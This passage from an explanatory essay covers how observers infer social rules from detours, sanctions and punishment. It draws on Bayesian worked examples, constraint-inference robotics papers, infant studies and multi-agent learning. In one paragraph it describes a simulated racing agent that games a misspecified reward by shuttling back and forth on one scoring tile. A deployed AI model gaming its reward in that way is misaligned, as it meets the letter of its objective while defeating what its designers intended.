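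| Steps by the path (4 across the grass) | Chance of taking it, no rule | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 8.4 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 55 | 0.75 |

About 27% of visitors would take the five-step path even without the rule, which limits what an observer can learn from seeing someone take it. However severe the penalty for breaking the rule, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.27, or 3.7. Three different visitors would have to take the five-step path, for a combined ratio of about 51, to provide as much evidence as one visitor on the eight-step path.

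Both routes end at the bench, so the value the visitor places on it adds the same amount to each and cancels out of the formula. A strong wish to sit down therefore explains why the visitor set out but not why they took a detour.

The assumed seriousness of the rule matters more. If the penalty for breaking it were only 2, many visitors would break it to save 4 steps, so the eight-step detour would raise belief in the rule only to 0.26. Seriousness also determines how strongly a trespass counts against the rule. One visitor cutting across the grass divides the odds in favour of the rule by about 400 if the penalty is 10, but lowers them by only a tenth if it is 2. An observer who doesn't know how serious the rule is should therefore consider both a strict and a mild version.

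### Other reasons for taking the long way

The figure of 0.75 comes from comparing the rule with only one alternative, that the visitor has no particular reason to avoid the grass. But the visitor might like the view from the path, wrongly believe that the lawn is flooded, or take the path out of habit. Suppose each of these explanations also has a prior of 0.05 and predicts the detour as well as the rule does, leaving 0.80 for no particular reason. After the detour, the rule and the three other explanations each have a probability of about 0.23. The observer can be fairly sure that the visitor had some reason, but has learned nothing about which one.

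Further observations can separate the explanations, because each predicts a different response to some change in the park.

| Change | Rule | Likes the view | Thinks lawn is flooded | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor sees a dog run across dry grass | Path | Path | Grass | Path |
| A fence hides the view from the path | Path | Grass | Path | Path |
| Visitor enters by a new gate with a similar choice of routes | Path | Path | Path | Grass |
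| The council paves over the lawn | Straight across | Path | Straight across | Path |

Watching other people also helps, for the same reason as in the tray example. Belief in the rule reaches 0.91 if three strangers each take the path once, but only 0.25 if one visitor takes it three times. However, an old flood warning left on the gate could mislead all three strangers.

Adults seem to allow for habit when they judge how efficient an action is. *Beyond rationality* (Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) proposed that people expect others to move efficiently relative to their own usual way of moving, rather than by an objective standard. In the first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's idiosyncratic movements and discounted them when interpreting its actions. In the second, people explained superfluous movement in their own words, and whether they attributed it to a goal depended on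 how inefficient it was for that agent. An observer who has seen a visitor meander across every open square should therefore learn little about any rule from watching them meander round a lawn.

Needless effort can also be a sign of play. *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search* reports that four- and five-year-olds infer that someone acting inefficiently is playing, and that they exert unnecessary effort themselves in play but not when they have a practical task. A child who hops round the edge of the lawn may be following a rule they have just made up.

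Relationships can also explain inefficient actions. Participants in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* read stories about food in which, for example, someone fetched a knife to divide a burrito instead of sharing bites. The characters' closeness affected what participants inferred about the characters' desires and the costs of their actions. In the park, a visitor might go round the lawn because a former partner is sitting on it, which a stranger could not guess from the route alone.

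### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Researchers in robotics use a more general form of the lawn calculation, called constraint inference. The learner infers which actions or states are off limits from what efficient agents avoid. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), the learner is given a model of the environment, the agents' goals, and some demonstrations. It then searches for the constraints that would make those demonstrations most probable.

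The calculation applies softmax choice to whole paths. If a path $\xi$ has total reward $R(\xi)$, its probability is

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over every path that is still allowed. Suppose the learner adds a constraint that no demonstration breaks. The numerators stay the same, but some paths drop out of the sum. If those paths had a total probability of $F$ before, the sum shrinks to $(1-F)Z$. Each demonstration becomes $1/(1-F)$ times more probable, and the likelihood of $N$ independent demonstrations grows by

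$$\left(\frac{1}{1-F}\right)^N$$

| Probability of the removed paths, $F$ | 1 demonstration | 3 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.87 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 98.2% | 56 | 172,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The last row shows the eight-step detour. Its ratio for one demonstration is slightly higher than the earlier figure because the constraint forbids crossing the grass, whereas a violation cost of 10 leaves a small chance of it. The formula has the same form as the size principle, but it uses the probability of the paths a rule allows instead of the number of cases the rule covers.

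A constraint on something people would rarely do anyway has a small $F$, so demonstrations provide almost no evidence for it. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated test, agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, under several constraints unknown to the learner. From 100 demonstrations, the learner recovered constraints on places, actions and types of terrain, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which agents heading right would hardly ever do. A newcomer would have the same trouble discovering a rule against sleeping on the lawn in January, when few people would do so anyway.

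The opposite error is to infer too much. If a learner can treat any combination of places and actions as forbidden, the most likely constraint is always the one that forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. After seeing one visitor, the learner would conclude that the park permits only the exact path that visitor took. Scobee and Sastry discuss restricting the learner to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the penalty as a trade-off between how much probability a constraint removes and how large it is.

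Their algorithm instead adds constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stops when the next one would barely improve the fit. The constraints it chooses remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. The algorithm still needs enough data. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping threshold, the predicted behaviour matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false. A newcomer to the park rarely sees even ten demonstrations, so a good prior matters more there than in the grid.

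Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. The learner first estimated how much people value short routes from recordings of them crossing the same space without the obstacle. It then placed several constraints where the obstacle stood, but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and added three constraints where there was nothing. The missed squares mattered little because the constraints it found already made people unlikely to enter them.

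The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so one trespasser would eliminate the lawn rule, just as one abandoned tray eliminates the tray norm for a learner that assumes perfect choices. The softmax learner with a violation penalty of 10 still gives the rule a probability of about 96% after three eight-step detours by different visitors and one trespass, provided the model includes no rival explanations.

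### Larger problems and other agents

Checking every place and action separately becomes impractical when a robot has many joints and can move continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of constraints with a neural network that estimates whether each action in each state is allowed. In the paper's example, an expert takes the longer route over the upper of two bridges because a lion occupies the lower one. The learner's simulator contains no lion, but the learner can infer from the expert's detour that it should avoid the lower bridge.

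Training alternates between two steps. The learner first finds the behaviour that earns the most known reward under its current estimate of the constraints. It then compares this behaviour with the expert's and adjusts the network to forbid more of what only the learner does. A penalty discourages it from forbidding more than the expert's behaviour requires. In tests with two simulated robots, one with 113 state variables, the learner learned to perform as well as the expert.

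An adapted imitation-learning method did equally well on these tests, so good results don't show that the learner had found the right constraints. In a more revealing test, Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints learned from a four-legged robot to a simple point-like robot with a different goal, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the constraints from their method allowed the new robots to perform at expert level. The constraints from the imitation method and a plain classifier forbade so much that the new robots broke no constraints but earned less reward than robots that ignored constraints.

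Transfer would be a good test for models of norms too. A newcomer who has only copied the first visitor's route may keep off the grass on the way to the bench but not know what to do on the way to the pond. But a learner that transfers a constraint to everyone will wrongly apply it to people the rule exempts, such as gardeners.

### Different rules, same behaviour

More data doesn't always identify the rule, because several constraints can predict the same behaviour. Suppose the direct route to the bench crosses three squares of grass. Forbidding any one, any two or all three of them blocks the route, so seven different sets of squares explain the detour equally well. Observing a thousand more visitors on the same errand would not show which set is forbidden. A penalty on larger sets would favour forbidding a single square, but would not indicate which one.

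Observing people with different destinations can narrow down which squares are forbidden. If a second visitor's direct route crosses only the middle square and they also go round, the middle square must be forbidden, which leaves four of the seven sets. If a third visitor walks over the first square, two remain. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a formal version of this idea, in which the learner looks for one constraint that explains experts' behaviour across several tasks. A vocabulary that includes "grass" also helps. When many routes cross the lawn, a constraint on grass rules them all out, so it explains the detours better than a constraint on any one square.

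An agent's caution can make a rule look wider than it is. A cyclist coming down a gravel slope may have to avoid the slope because they couldn't stop before reaching the forbidden grass. An observer who sees only the detour may infer that the slope is forbidden too. That ban would be too broad for a pedestrian, who could stop in time. *Your learned constraint is secretly a backward reachable tube* (2025) makes a related point in its title. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which an agent can no longer avoid the forbidden ones. The rule an observer infers from a detour therefore depends partly on what the demonstrator's body or vehicle can do.

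For norms, the most serious ambiguity is between a rule and a physical limit. Scobee and Sastry use the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both as constraints, so it can't tell a muddy lawn from a forbidden one any better than a model with a single cost can. Observing whether people act differently in front of others could provide further evidence. A visitor who crosses the lawn when alone but goes around it when others are present probably has a social reason, since the lawn is equally muddy in both cases.

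### When the observer doesn't know what people want

Constraint inference usually assumes that the learner knows the reward. The 2025 work on control barrier functions defines inverse constraint learning as inferring the unknown constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. Anwar and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the main task is often easy to specify, and only the list of things to avoid is hard. This seems fair for a robot sent to fetch a parcel, but less safe for a stranger in a park, whose goal the learner may not know.

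The observer in the lawn example assumed that each step reduces a visitor's utility by 1. Someone out for a stroll might lose only 0.1 per step. In that case, 40% of such visitors would take the eight-step path even without a rule, and seeing one do so should raise the observer's belief in a rule only to 0.12. Someone who is late might lose 2 per step, and the same detour should raise that belief above 0.99. A newcomer trying to discover rules can therefore learn more by watching people in a hurry.

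A wrongly specified reward can also lead a learner to infer a constraint that nobody imposed. In another of Anwar and colleagues' tests, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile on a racing track. Its designers wanted it to go round the track, but it could earn more by moving back and forth on one tile. After learning a constraint from an expert that drove round the track, the agent did the same. The constraint made up for a badly chosen reward, which is useful in engineering, but an observer who inferred the same constraint in a community might mistake it for one of the community's rules.

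Even without a hidden rule, a single action doesn't fix how much someone wants a goal or how hard they find it to reach. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, write the utility of an action $a$ that leads to state $s$ as

$$U(a,s) = R(s) - C(a)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $C$ the cost. If Sally climbs a wall for a cookie, she may love cookies and find climbing hard, or be an easy climber with a mild interest in cookies. Her action shows only that the reward outweighed the cost. The observer needs independent knowledge of one to estimate the other.

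Recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) extends constraint inference to settings with more than one objective. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) deals with learning from safe behaviour alone, and its tests include collision avoidance by a quadcopter. A newcomer who sees people follow a rule but never break it faces a similar problem. However, the hazards in the paper are physical, so avoiding them doesn't show that a method could recognise a norm.

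### What infants and children infer from effort

In three experiments with a total of 60 six-month-olds, Liu and Spelke (2016) found that infants expected an agent to take the most efficient path available. Researchers usually test such expectations by measuring how long infants look at an event, since infants tend to look longer at surprising events.

*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reviews studies in which infants repeatedly watched a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer when the ball made the same jump than when it took a new, straight route. Infants who had first seen the ball jump when the obstacle was not in its way did not show this difference. Infants therefore seem to have linked the jump to the obstacle and the goal, rather than preferring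 one movement.

Csibra argues that infants can infer any one of an action, its goal and the physical constraints from the other two. Inferring the constraints is closest to the lawn example. In *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (2003), Csibra, Biro and colleagues showed infants a ball that jumped on its way to another ball while a screen hid the space beneath the jump. When the screen was removed, twelve-month-olds looked longer if there was no obstacle behind it, but nine-month-olds did not. No law of physics required an obstacle, so the older infants had apparently inferred one because the jump would otherwise have seemed unnecessary.

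These infants may have inferred the obstacle without attributing any thoughts to the ball. In Csibra's account, they need only assume that the action is an efficient way to reach the goal, given the circumstances. That assumption is enough to infer a physical obstacle, but inferring the false belief in the lawn example requires more, because a mistaken visitor avoids an obstacle that isn't there.

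Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants use the same reasoning to infer how much an agent values a goal. Their 80 infants watched an agent clear a low barrier to reach one character but refuse a medium one, then clear a medium barrier to reach another character but refuse a high one. In other experiments, the agent faced steeper ramps or wider gaps instead. When both characters were later equally easy to reach, infants looked longer if the agent chose the one for which it had accepted less effort (an average of 27 seconds, compared with 22). They seem to have inferred that the agent valued the other character more.

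Liu and colleagues model this as inverse planning in which the observer infers rewards and costs together. In these experiments, the effort required was visible and there was no easier way to reach the goal, so the effort was evidence of how much the agent valued the goal. In the lawn example, an easier route is available, so the extra effort is evidence of whatever makes that route unattractive. An infant who can draw the first inference has many of the abilities needed for the second, but not the idea of a rule.

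By the age of five or six, children can also infer that an action is hard for someone if they know what that person wants. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues told children that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, while Grover liked both equally. Both puppets took a cookie when the treats were on a low box. When the cookie was on a tall box and the cracker on the low one, both took the cracker. Asked which puppet couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children chose Cookie Monster, who had more reason to climb. In a version with different treats, where Grover had the preference, 13 of 16 chose Grover.

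The children could also set up an informative test. To find out whether a puppet could climb, 14 of 16 put its favourite treat on the tall box and the other treat on the low one. An observer in the park could use the same strategy by asking a visitor to hurry and fetch something from the far side of the lawn.

In *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*, Pesowski, Quy and colleagues (2020) tested when children take similar actions by two people as a sign of copying. The 52 children, aged seven to nine, saw pairs of toy train tracks built by two puppets, who were supposed to make the train's journey as quick as possible. Children said that one puppet had copied the other for 67% of inefficient tracks and 33% of efficient ones. When a barrier on the board made a roundabout design the most efficient one available, children were less likely to say that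 one puppet had copied it from the other.

In a second experiment, 160 children aged four and five built a tool to reach a button in a box, and a puppet built an identical tool. When all ten designs would have worked, 69% of children said the puppet had copied them. When only one design would have worked, 40% said so. Children had less need to explain the match by copying when there was a practical reason for it.

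Two visitors who take the same strange route round the lawn would therefore suggest a common source for their behaviour. But these children inferred copying, which is another alternative explanation to a rule, since the second visitor may have followed the first.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether adults or children infer a social rule from watching someone take a longer route than necessary. Tan and Ong asked adults directly about norms, but did not vary the effort needed to comply in their stories about trays and littering. The infant experiments involved needless effort, but tested inferences about obstacles and values.

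The most closely related studies concern social groups. *The early social significance of shared ritual actions* showed 16-month-olds two people turning on a light with either the same unnecessary action or different ones. Infants expect people who share such an action to affiliate. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* (Bas and Mascaro, 2023) similarly argues that an inefficient action can become a social signal when others reproduce it. But a fan who wears a team's scarf in summer signals membership without necessarily following a rule. Over-imitation, the related habit of copying visibly unnecessary steps, raises the same question of whether children think they *should* do what they copy.

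In a fairly simple direct test, participants could watch unfamiliar people cross an empty room by walking round a coloured patch of floor. Researchers could vary the length of the detour and the number of people who make it, then ask separately whether stepping on the patch is forbidden, dangerous or merely unpleasant. If the lawn model describes how people reason, longer detours should strengthen all three explanations, while detours by different people should particularly strengthen "forbidden" and "dangerous". Participants who answer "forbidden" after a single detour would have to be relying largely on a prior expectation about rules, because the route fits the other explanations just as well.

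## Learning from reactions to violations

An objection like the bystander's in Tan and Ong's experiment can be stronger evidence of a norm than many observations of compliance, provided the observer can work out what the objection was about and why the person made it. Someone who walks around a lawn may have private reasons for doing so, but when one person tells another off, the observer learns that someone else cares about the behavior.

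### What one sanction is worth

Suppose a visitor sits in the courtyard of a block of flats and sees a woman wheel her bicycle across it. The visitor thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the residents have a rule against this. If there is a rule, a resident objects to 40% of such crossings; if there isn't, a resident still objects to 2%, perhaps out of bad temper. A resident then shouts at the woman. This is 20 times more probable if there is a rule, so the odds of a rule rise from 1:4 to 5:1, which is a probability of 0.83.

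Each crossing that draws no reaction multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.6/0.98, or about 0.61. After five such crossings, the probability that it exists falls from 0.2 to about 0.02.

Compliance is much weaker evidence here. Suppose 95% of people with bicycles go round by the street if there is a rule, and 80% do so without one because the street is just as quick. Each person who goes round is evidence for the rule by a ratio of only 1.19 to 1, so it would take 18 of them to match the shout. Even if everyone obeyed the rule, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, whereas the ratio for a shout could reach 1/0.02, or 50.

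This comparison slightly overstates the evidence from the sanction, because a resident can only object after someone has crossed, and the crossing is evidence against the rule. On these figures, 5% of people cross if there is a rule and 20% if there isn't. Taken together, the crossing and the shout therefore favour the rule by 5 to 1, about as strongly as seeing nine people go round.

As with the parent and the toys on the stairs, how strongly silence counts as evidence against a rule depends on how often people object to violations. If residents objected to 5% of violations, five crossings without an objection would lower belief in the rule only from 0.2 to 0.18.

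### Which feature of the act was wrong

The visitor can't tell from the shout what the woman did wrong. She was pushing a bicycle, it was after dark, and she didn't live there. Suppose the visitor is now sure there is a rule and thinks it equally likely to forbid bicycles, crossings after dark, or outsiders.

Seeing an act with only one of these features would help an observer work out what the rule prohibits, especially if someone objects to the act. If a resident crosses with a bicycle at noon and a neighbour shouts at them, the probability that the rule concerns bicycles rises from 33% to 91%. If nobody shouts, it falls only to 23%, because residents miss or ignore many violations.

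### Whether the punisher is upholding a rule

The visitor also has to consider who is shouting. If everyone knows that this resident is spiteful and shouts at 30% of people with bicycles even without a rule, a shout is only 1.33 times as probable if there is a rule. The visitor's probability that the rule exists then rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

More often, an observer doesn't know what the punisher is like and has to infer it from the same event. The table uses assumed rates of objection. If there is no rule, a fair resident objects to 2% of crossings and a spiteful one objects to 30%. If there is a rule, both object to 40%.

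| Belief in the rule before | Belief that the resident is spiteful before | Belief in the rule after a shout | Belief that the resident is spiteful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The observers in the second and third rows start with the same beliefs about the resident but different beliefs about the rule. After the same shout, the observer in the second row mostly concludes that there is a rule, while the one in the third row mostly concludes that the resident is spiteful.

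More reactions help most if they come from different people. If the observer in the second row hears the same resident shout at two people, belief in the rule reaches 0.81. If two residents each shout once, it reaches 0.95, because two residents are less likely to both be spiteful than one is to be spiteful. As with the diners' wishes, this assumes that the residents' tempers are independent.

### Punishment as a message

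In the courtyard example, the shout was an event with a fixed probability. Several psychologists instead treat punishment as something people choose partly for what it will communicate.

In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) compared two accounts of how people train a learner. Teachers might use rewards and punishments to make some actions more rewarding than others, or to tell the learner which actions are right. The accounts differ when a teacher rewards every step towards a goal, because a learner that only seeks rewards could keep collecting them by stepping back and forth. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use feedback as communication.

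Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicated something, and in some situations preferred it. Participants also expected learning to depend on how easily the offender could infer the message. A harmless punishment such as a frown can therefore be as informative as a fine, and the size of the penalty matters less than whether people can tell what it was for.

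A punisher may also want to send a message about themselves. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) models someone who weighs the consequences of punishing for themselves, the target and society, and who also cares about their reputation. The model represents reputation as the probability that an audience, reasoning by inverse planning, will form the impression the punisher wants. If the punisher wants to look unselfish, the model predicts that a personal loss from punishing can make them more likely to punish, and a reward can make them less likely.

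The simulations reproduced several published findings. People punished an unfair stranger more often, and more harshly, when a future partner in a money game was watching. They punished less if they had already had a chance to show generosity by helping. They also punished less when offered a small payment for punishing, though a very large payment made them willing again. However, Radkani and colleagues chose the model's parameters by hand to illustrate these patterns, so the match shows only that the model can produce them.

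The sanctions a newcomer sees in public may therefore be a poor guide to how often people sanction in private. A resident might shout because the newcomer is watching. The shout is still good evidence of a rule if residents shout in front of others only when there is a rule to uphold, but it is weaker evidence than it appears if they also do it to look tough.

### Inferring wrongness and motives together

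Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, turned from the punisher to the observer. They proposed that people work out how wrong an act was and what motivated the punisher in a single inference. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, extended the model and tested it on a larger scale. In the later version, an authority chooses a response $p$, such as a harsh punishment, a mild one or nothing, according to its utility:

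$$U(p) = \alpha_{\text{target}}\,U_{\text{target}}(p) + \alpha_0\,\alpha_{\text{justice}}\,U_{\text{justice}}(p) + \alpha_1\,\alpha_{\text{self}}\,U_{\text{self}}(p)$$

$U_{\text{target}}$ is the harm to the person punished (the target), written as a negative number, and $U_{\text{self}}$ is the authority's own gain or loss. $U_{\text{justice}}$ is highest when the punishment is proportional to the wrongness of the act, and falls when the punishment is too lenient or too harsh. Each weight $\alpha$ with a named subscript measures a motive, so an authority with a negative $\alpha_{\text{target}}$ wants to hurt the target. The constants $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ set the scale.

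The authority chooses by the softmax rule, and the observer inverts this choice. If $w$ is the wrongness of the act and $\alpha$ stands for all three motives,

$$P(w, \alpha \mid p) \propto P(p \mid w, \alpha)\,P(w, \alpha)$$

A harsh punishment is probable if the act was very wrong and the authority cares about justice, or if the authority dislikes the target. An observer who is confident that the authority is fair will therefore treat a harsh punishment as evidence that the act was very wrong, while one who is confident that the act was harmless will treat it as evidence that the authority dislikes the target.

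Radkani and Saxe tested this with 100 US adults, who read about invented societies in which an authority catches somebody doing an unfamiliar act. Some stories described the authority's concern for justice, and others described how harmful the act was. Participants rated the act and the authority before learning the authority's response, then again for each of three possible responses. They rated a punished act about 1.7 points more wrong than an unpunished one on a seven-point scale when they believed the authority cared about justice, and about 0.8 points more wrong when they believed it didn't.

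The 2025 paper repeated this with 358 adults and found the same pattern, with differences of about 1.3 and 0.7 points. It also found that, compared with doing nothing, punishing a seriously wrong act made the authority seem about 2.2 points more concerned with justice, while punishing a harmless act made it seem about 1.5 points less concerned.

Two more studies varied the authority's relationship with the target and the personal consequences of punishing. Participants learned more about an act when the authority was the target's ally and punished it, or was the target's competitor and did not, because neither response fits the authority's likely bias. In the courtyard, the visitor should take more notice if the person shouting is the woman's friend.

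Radkani and colleagues fitted the model to the first study and used the same parameters to predict the other two. They compared the model with simple regressions that predicted each belief separately, either from the harm to the target or from that harm plus the consequences for the authority. The table gives correlations between predicted and actual changes in belief.

| Belief about | Joint inference | Harm to target only | Harm and consequences for authority |
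|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

This is stronger evidence than a good fit to one set of stories, because the participants were new and some conditions had no equivalent in the first study. The model still missed two patterns. Participants judged an authority to be more just when it acted against its own interest, regardless of what it did, and more selfish when its response was unjust.

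The regressions are also fairly weak comparisons because they ignore what participants believed beforehand. In the first study, they still performed worse than the model after prior beliefs about the same variable were added, which supports joint inference. People might nonetheless reach similar answers by a rule of thumb, such as "a punishment that seems too harsh means the punisher is biased". *Inference from social evaluation*, which models what adults infer from judgments such as blame and praise, acknowledges this possibility for its own participants.

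These experiments leave out part of the newcomer's task. The stories named the offending act, so participants didn't have to decide which feature of it was wrong. They also rated how morally wrong the act was in that society, which isn't quite the same as judging whether a rule exists. A cafeteria, for example, may have a firm rule about trays that nobody considers moral.

### When more punishment doesn't produce agreement

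In a fourth study, Radkani and colleagues showed people the same authority harshly punishing the same act on four consecutive days. One group had learned beforehand that the act was harmful. A second group knew nothing about the act but believed the authority was just. By the end, both groups thought the act was wrong and the authority was just.

A third group had learned that the act was harmless. After the four punishments, its members still rated the act 2 points less wrong than the first group did. Both groups had started out unsure about the authority, but their final ratings of how much the authority cared about justice were 1.7 points apart.

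The third group came to see the act as somewhat more wrong, and punishment never fully backfired by persuading people that the act was good. Radkani and colleagues say that to predict such a backfire, a model would need observers who suspect that the authority gains by suppressing good behaviour.

An authority that anticipates these reactions has to choose between changing people's views of the act and protecting its own reputation. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* simulates authorities with each of these aims when their audiences are polarised. Its results are predictions for future experiments, but they suggest that newcomers to a divided community may also find it harder to learn norms from sanctions, because the pattern of sanctions may depend on whose approval the punisher wants.

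### Infants who overhear anger

Children respond to anger aimed at somebody else long before they can follow a story about a just authority. In *Emotional Eavesdropping*, Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007) had 18-month-olds watch an experimenter do something with an unfamiliar object, such as pulling apart a toy dumbbell. A second adult then came in, saw the action and spoke to the experimenter either angrily or neutrally for about seven seconds. The angry words, such as "aggravating", were too difficult for most infants, so they presumably relied on her face and tone. The second adult then fell silent and looked neutral while the infant could play with the object.

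Infants who had overheard anger were more hesitant to copy the action if the angry adult was watching. Her earlier anger made no difference if she had left the room (first experiment) or turned her back (second experiment). Repacholi and Meltzoff (2008) found that infants also played freely when she faced them but was reading a magazine or had her eyes closed. The infants therefore had not simply caught her bad mood, because that would have made them hesitate whether or not she was looking.

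This ability may take time to develop. Repacholi and Meltzoff describe earlier work in which ten-month-olds were less wary of a stranger after their mother spoke warmly to them about that person, but not after they heard her greet the stranger warmly.

The results don't show that infants infer a rule, because an infant who expects this adult to get angry and wants to avoid it would behave the same way. Infants play freely when she can't see them, which fits that explanation well, although people who know a rule also break it when nobody is looking.

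Later experiments suggest that infants learn something about the angry person. Repacholi, Meltzoff and colleagues (2016), in *Infants' generalizations about other people's emotions*, studied 15-month-olds who saw an adult react angrily to several actions. The infants then hesitated over a new object, even though the adult had not seen anyone use it. In *The web of emotion understanding in human infants* (2018), Repacholi and Meltzoff interpret this as a sign that the infants saw the adult as prone to anger. They also report that infants quickly handed over toys when a previously angry adult asked for them, perhaps to appease her.

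*Will You Be Angry Too?* (Ruba, 2016), a study of 128 infants aged 15 months, reports a result that is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. After three episodes in which one adult got angry, a different adult came in, showed no emotion and watched the infant with a new object. These infants were just as hesitant as those who faced the original angry adult. They may have expected other adults to be angry too, or learned something like a rule against playing with the experimenter's things.

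A better test of rule learning would vary how many people get angry and how many actions anger them. If three adults each object to pulling apart the dumbbell, a rule about the dumbbell is a good explanation. If one adult objects to three different actions, her temper is a better explanation. An infant who can distinguish these cases should avoid the dumbbell in front of a fourth adult in the first case, but in the second should avoid new toys only in front of the angry adult.

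Nobody seems to have fitted a joint-inference model to this infant evidence. Doing so would be difficult because an infant's hesitation is a single measure that could reflect a belief about the act, the adult or the chance of being caught. Radkani and colleagues tested only adults in the United States and left open whether children learn norms by the same inferences.

### Learning from sanctions through reward

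An artificial agent can also learn to avoid a forbidden act without inferring anything about rules or motives. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward, so it treats a sanction as just a loss that sometimes follows an action.

This usually takes much more experience than the single shout at somebody else that made the visitor on the bench fairly confident. Suppose crossing the courtyard is worth 1 unit, being shouted at subtracts 5, and residents shout at 40% of those who cross with a bicycle. Crossing with a bicycle is then worth −1 on average. An agent that starts with an estimate of 1 and moves it 1% of the way towards each outcome needs about 69 crossings and 28 shouts before its average estimate falls below zero. If it moved 10% of the way, seven crossings would be enough, but its estimate would fluctuate much more with chance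 outcomes.

Agents in simulated worlds also have to learn how to move, how to recognize what they see, and which earlier action caused a loss. Training often takes millions of time steps. Comparing a reinforcement learner with the visitor is a little unfair, though, because only the visitor starts with a list of candidate rules and good estimates of how often people shout.

An agent that can learn from sanctions on others needs less trial and error of its own. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2023), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues gave simulated agents access to every sanction in their group. Each agent trained a classifier to predict whether the group would approve or disapprove of a behaviour, and had a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group. Norms emerged among these agents, and under some conditions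 the norms helped the group solve collective action problems.

The agents still learned how to act from reward over long training, but the classifier also let them learn from sanctions they observed, roughly as an eavesdropper would. The classifier had no separate variable for the punisher's motives, so an agent that saw sanctions mostly from one spiteful neighbour would have no principled way to discount them. Because the agent was motivated to punish with the group, it could then spread that neighbour's preferences.

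### Why harmless rules can help

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to study how a population learns to enforce rules. The agents forage for berries, some of which are poisonous. The poison acts only after a delay, so agents have difficulty connecting the harm with the berry. When eating the poisonous berry is taboo and other agents punish it, the immediate penalty makes the connection easier to learn.

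Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the population's overall returns, even though this "silly rule" deprived agents of good food and exposed them to more punishment. The extra rule gave agents more practice at recognising and punishing violations. Once they did this reliably, others learned to obey both taboos, including the useful one.

Agents can get little practice at punishing violations of an important rule when those violations are rare. In a hypothetical case where they occur in 1% of encounters, an agent has an 18% chance of meeting at least one in 20 encounters. If violations of a harmless rule occur in another 9%, the chance of meeting a violation of either rule rises to 88%. The agent can learn how to punish from the frequent violations and apply the skill to the rare ones. An earlier report on this game, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn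 stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020), found the better outcomes with harmless rules in the middle stages of learning, as one would expect if practice matters less once agents are competent.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) argues that harmless rules make it easier to see whether a group enforces its rules. In the courtyard, a visitor who had watched residents correct each other over where to leave umbrellas could better estimate the 40% enforcement rate, and would know how much to infer when nobody objects to a bicycle.

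The berry simulation doesn't explain why a community would adopt a silly rule. The researchers put both taboos into the game and rewarded agents for punishing violations, so the agents only had to learn to enforce existing rules. The benefit also depends on the skill carrying over from one rule to the other. If residents enforce the umbrella rule strictly but are lax about bicycles, a visitor who assumes one enforcement rate for both will be too quick to conclude from their silence that bicycles are allowed.

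## Comparing the models with children

Most of the data on trays, littering and punishment come from adults, but modellers also want to explain how young children learn norms so quickly. A hard case for any model is a three-year-old who sees one pointless action, hears nobody approve or object, and then corrects someone else for doing it differently.

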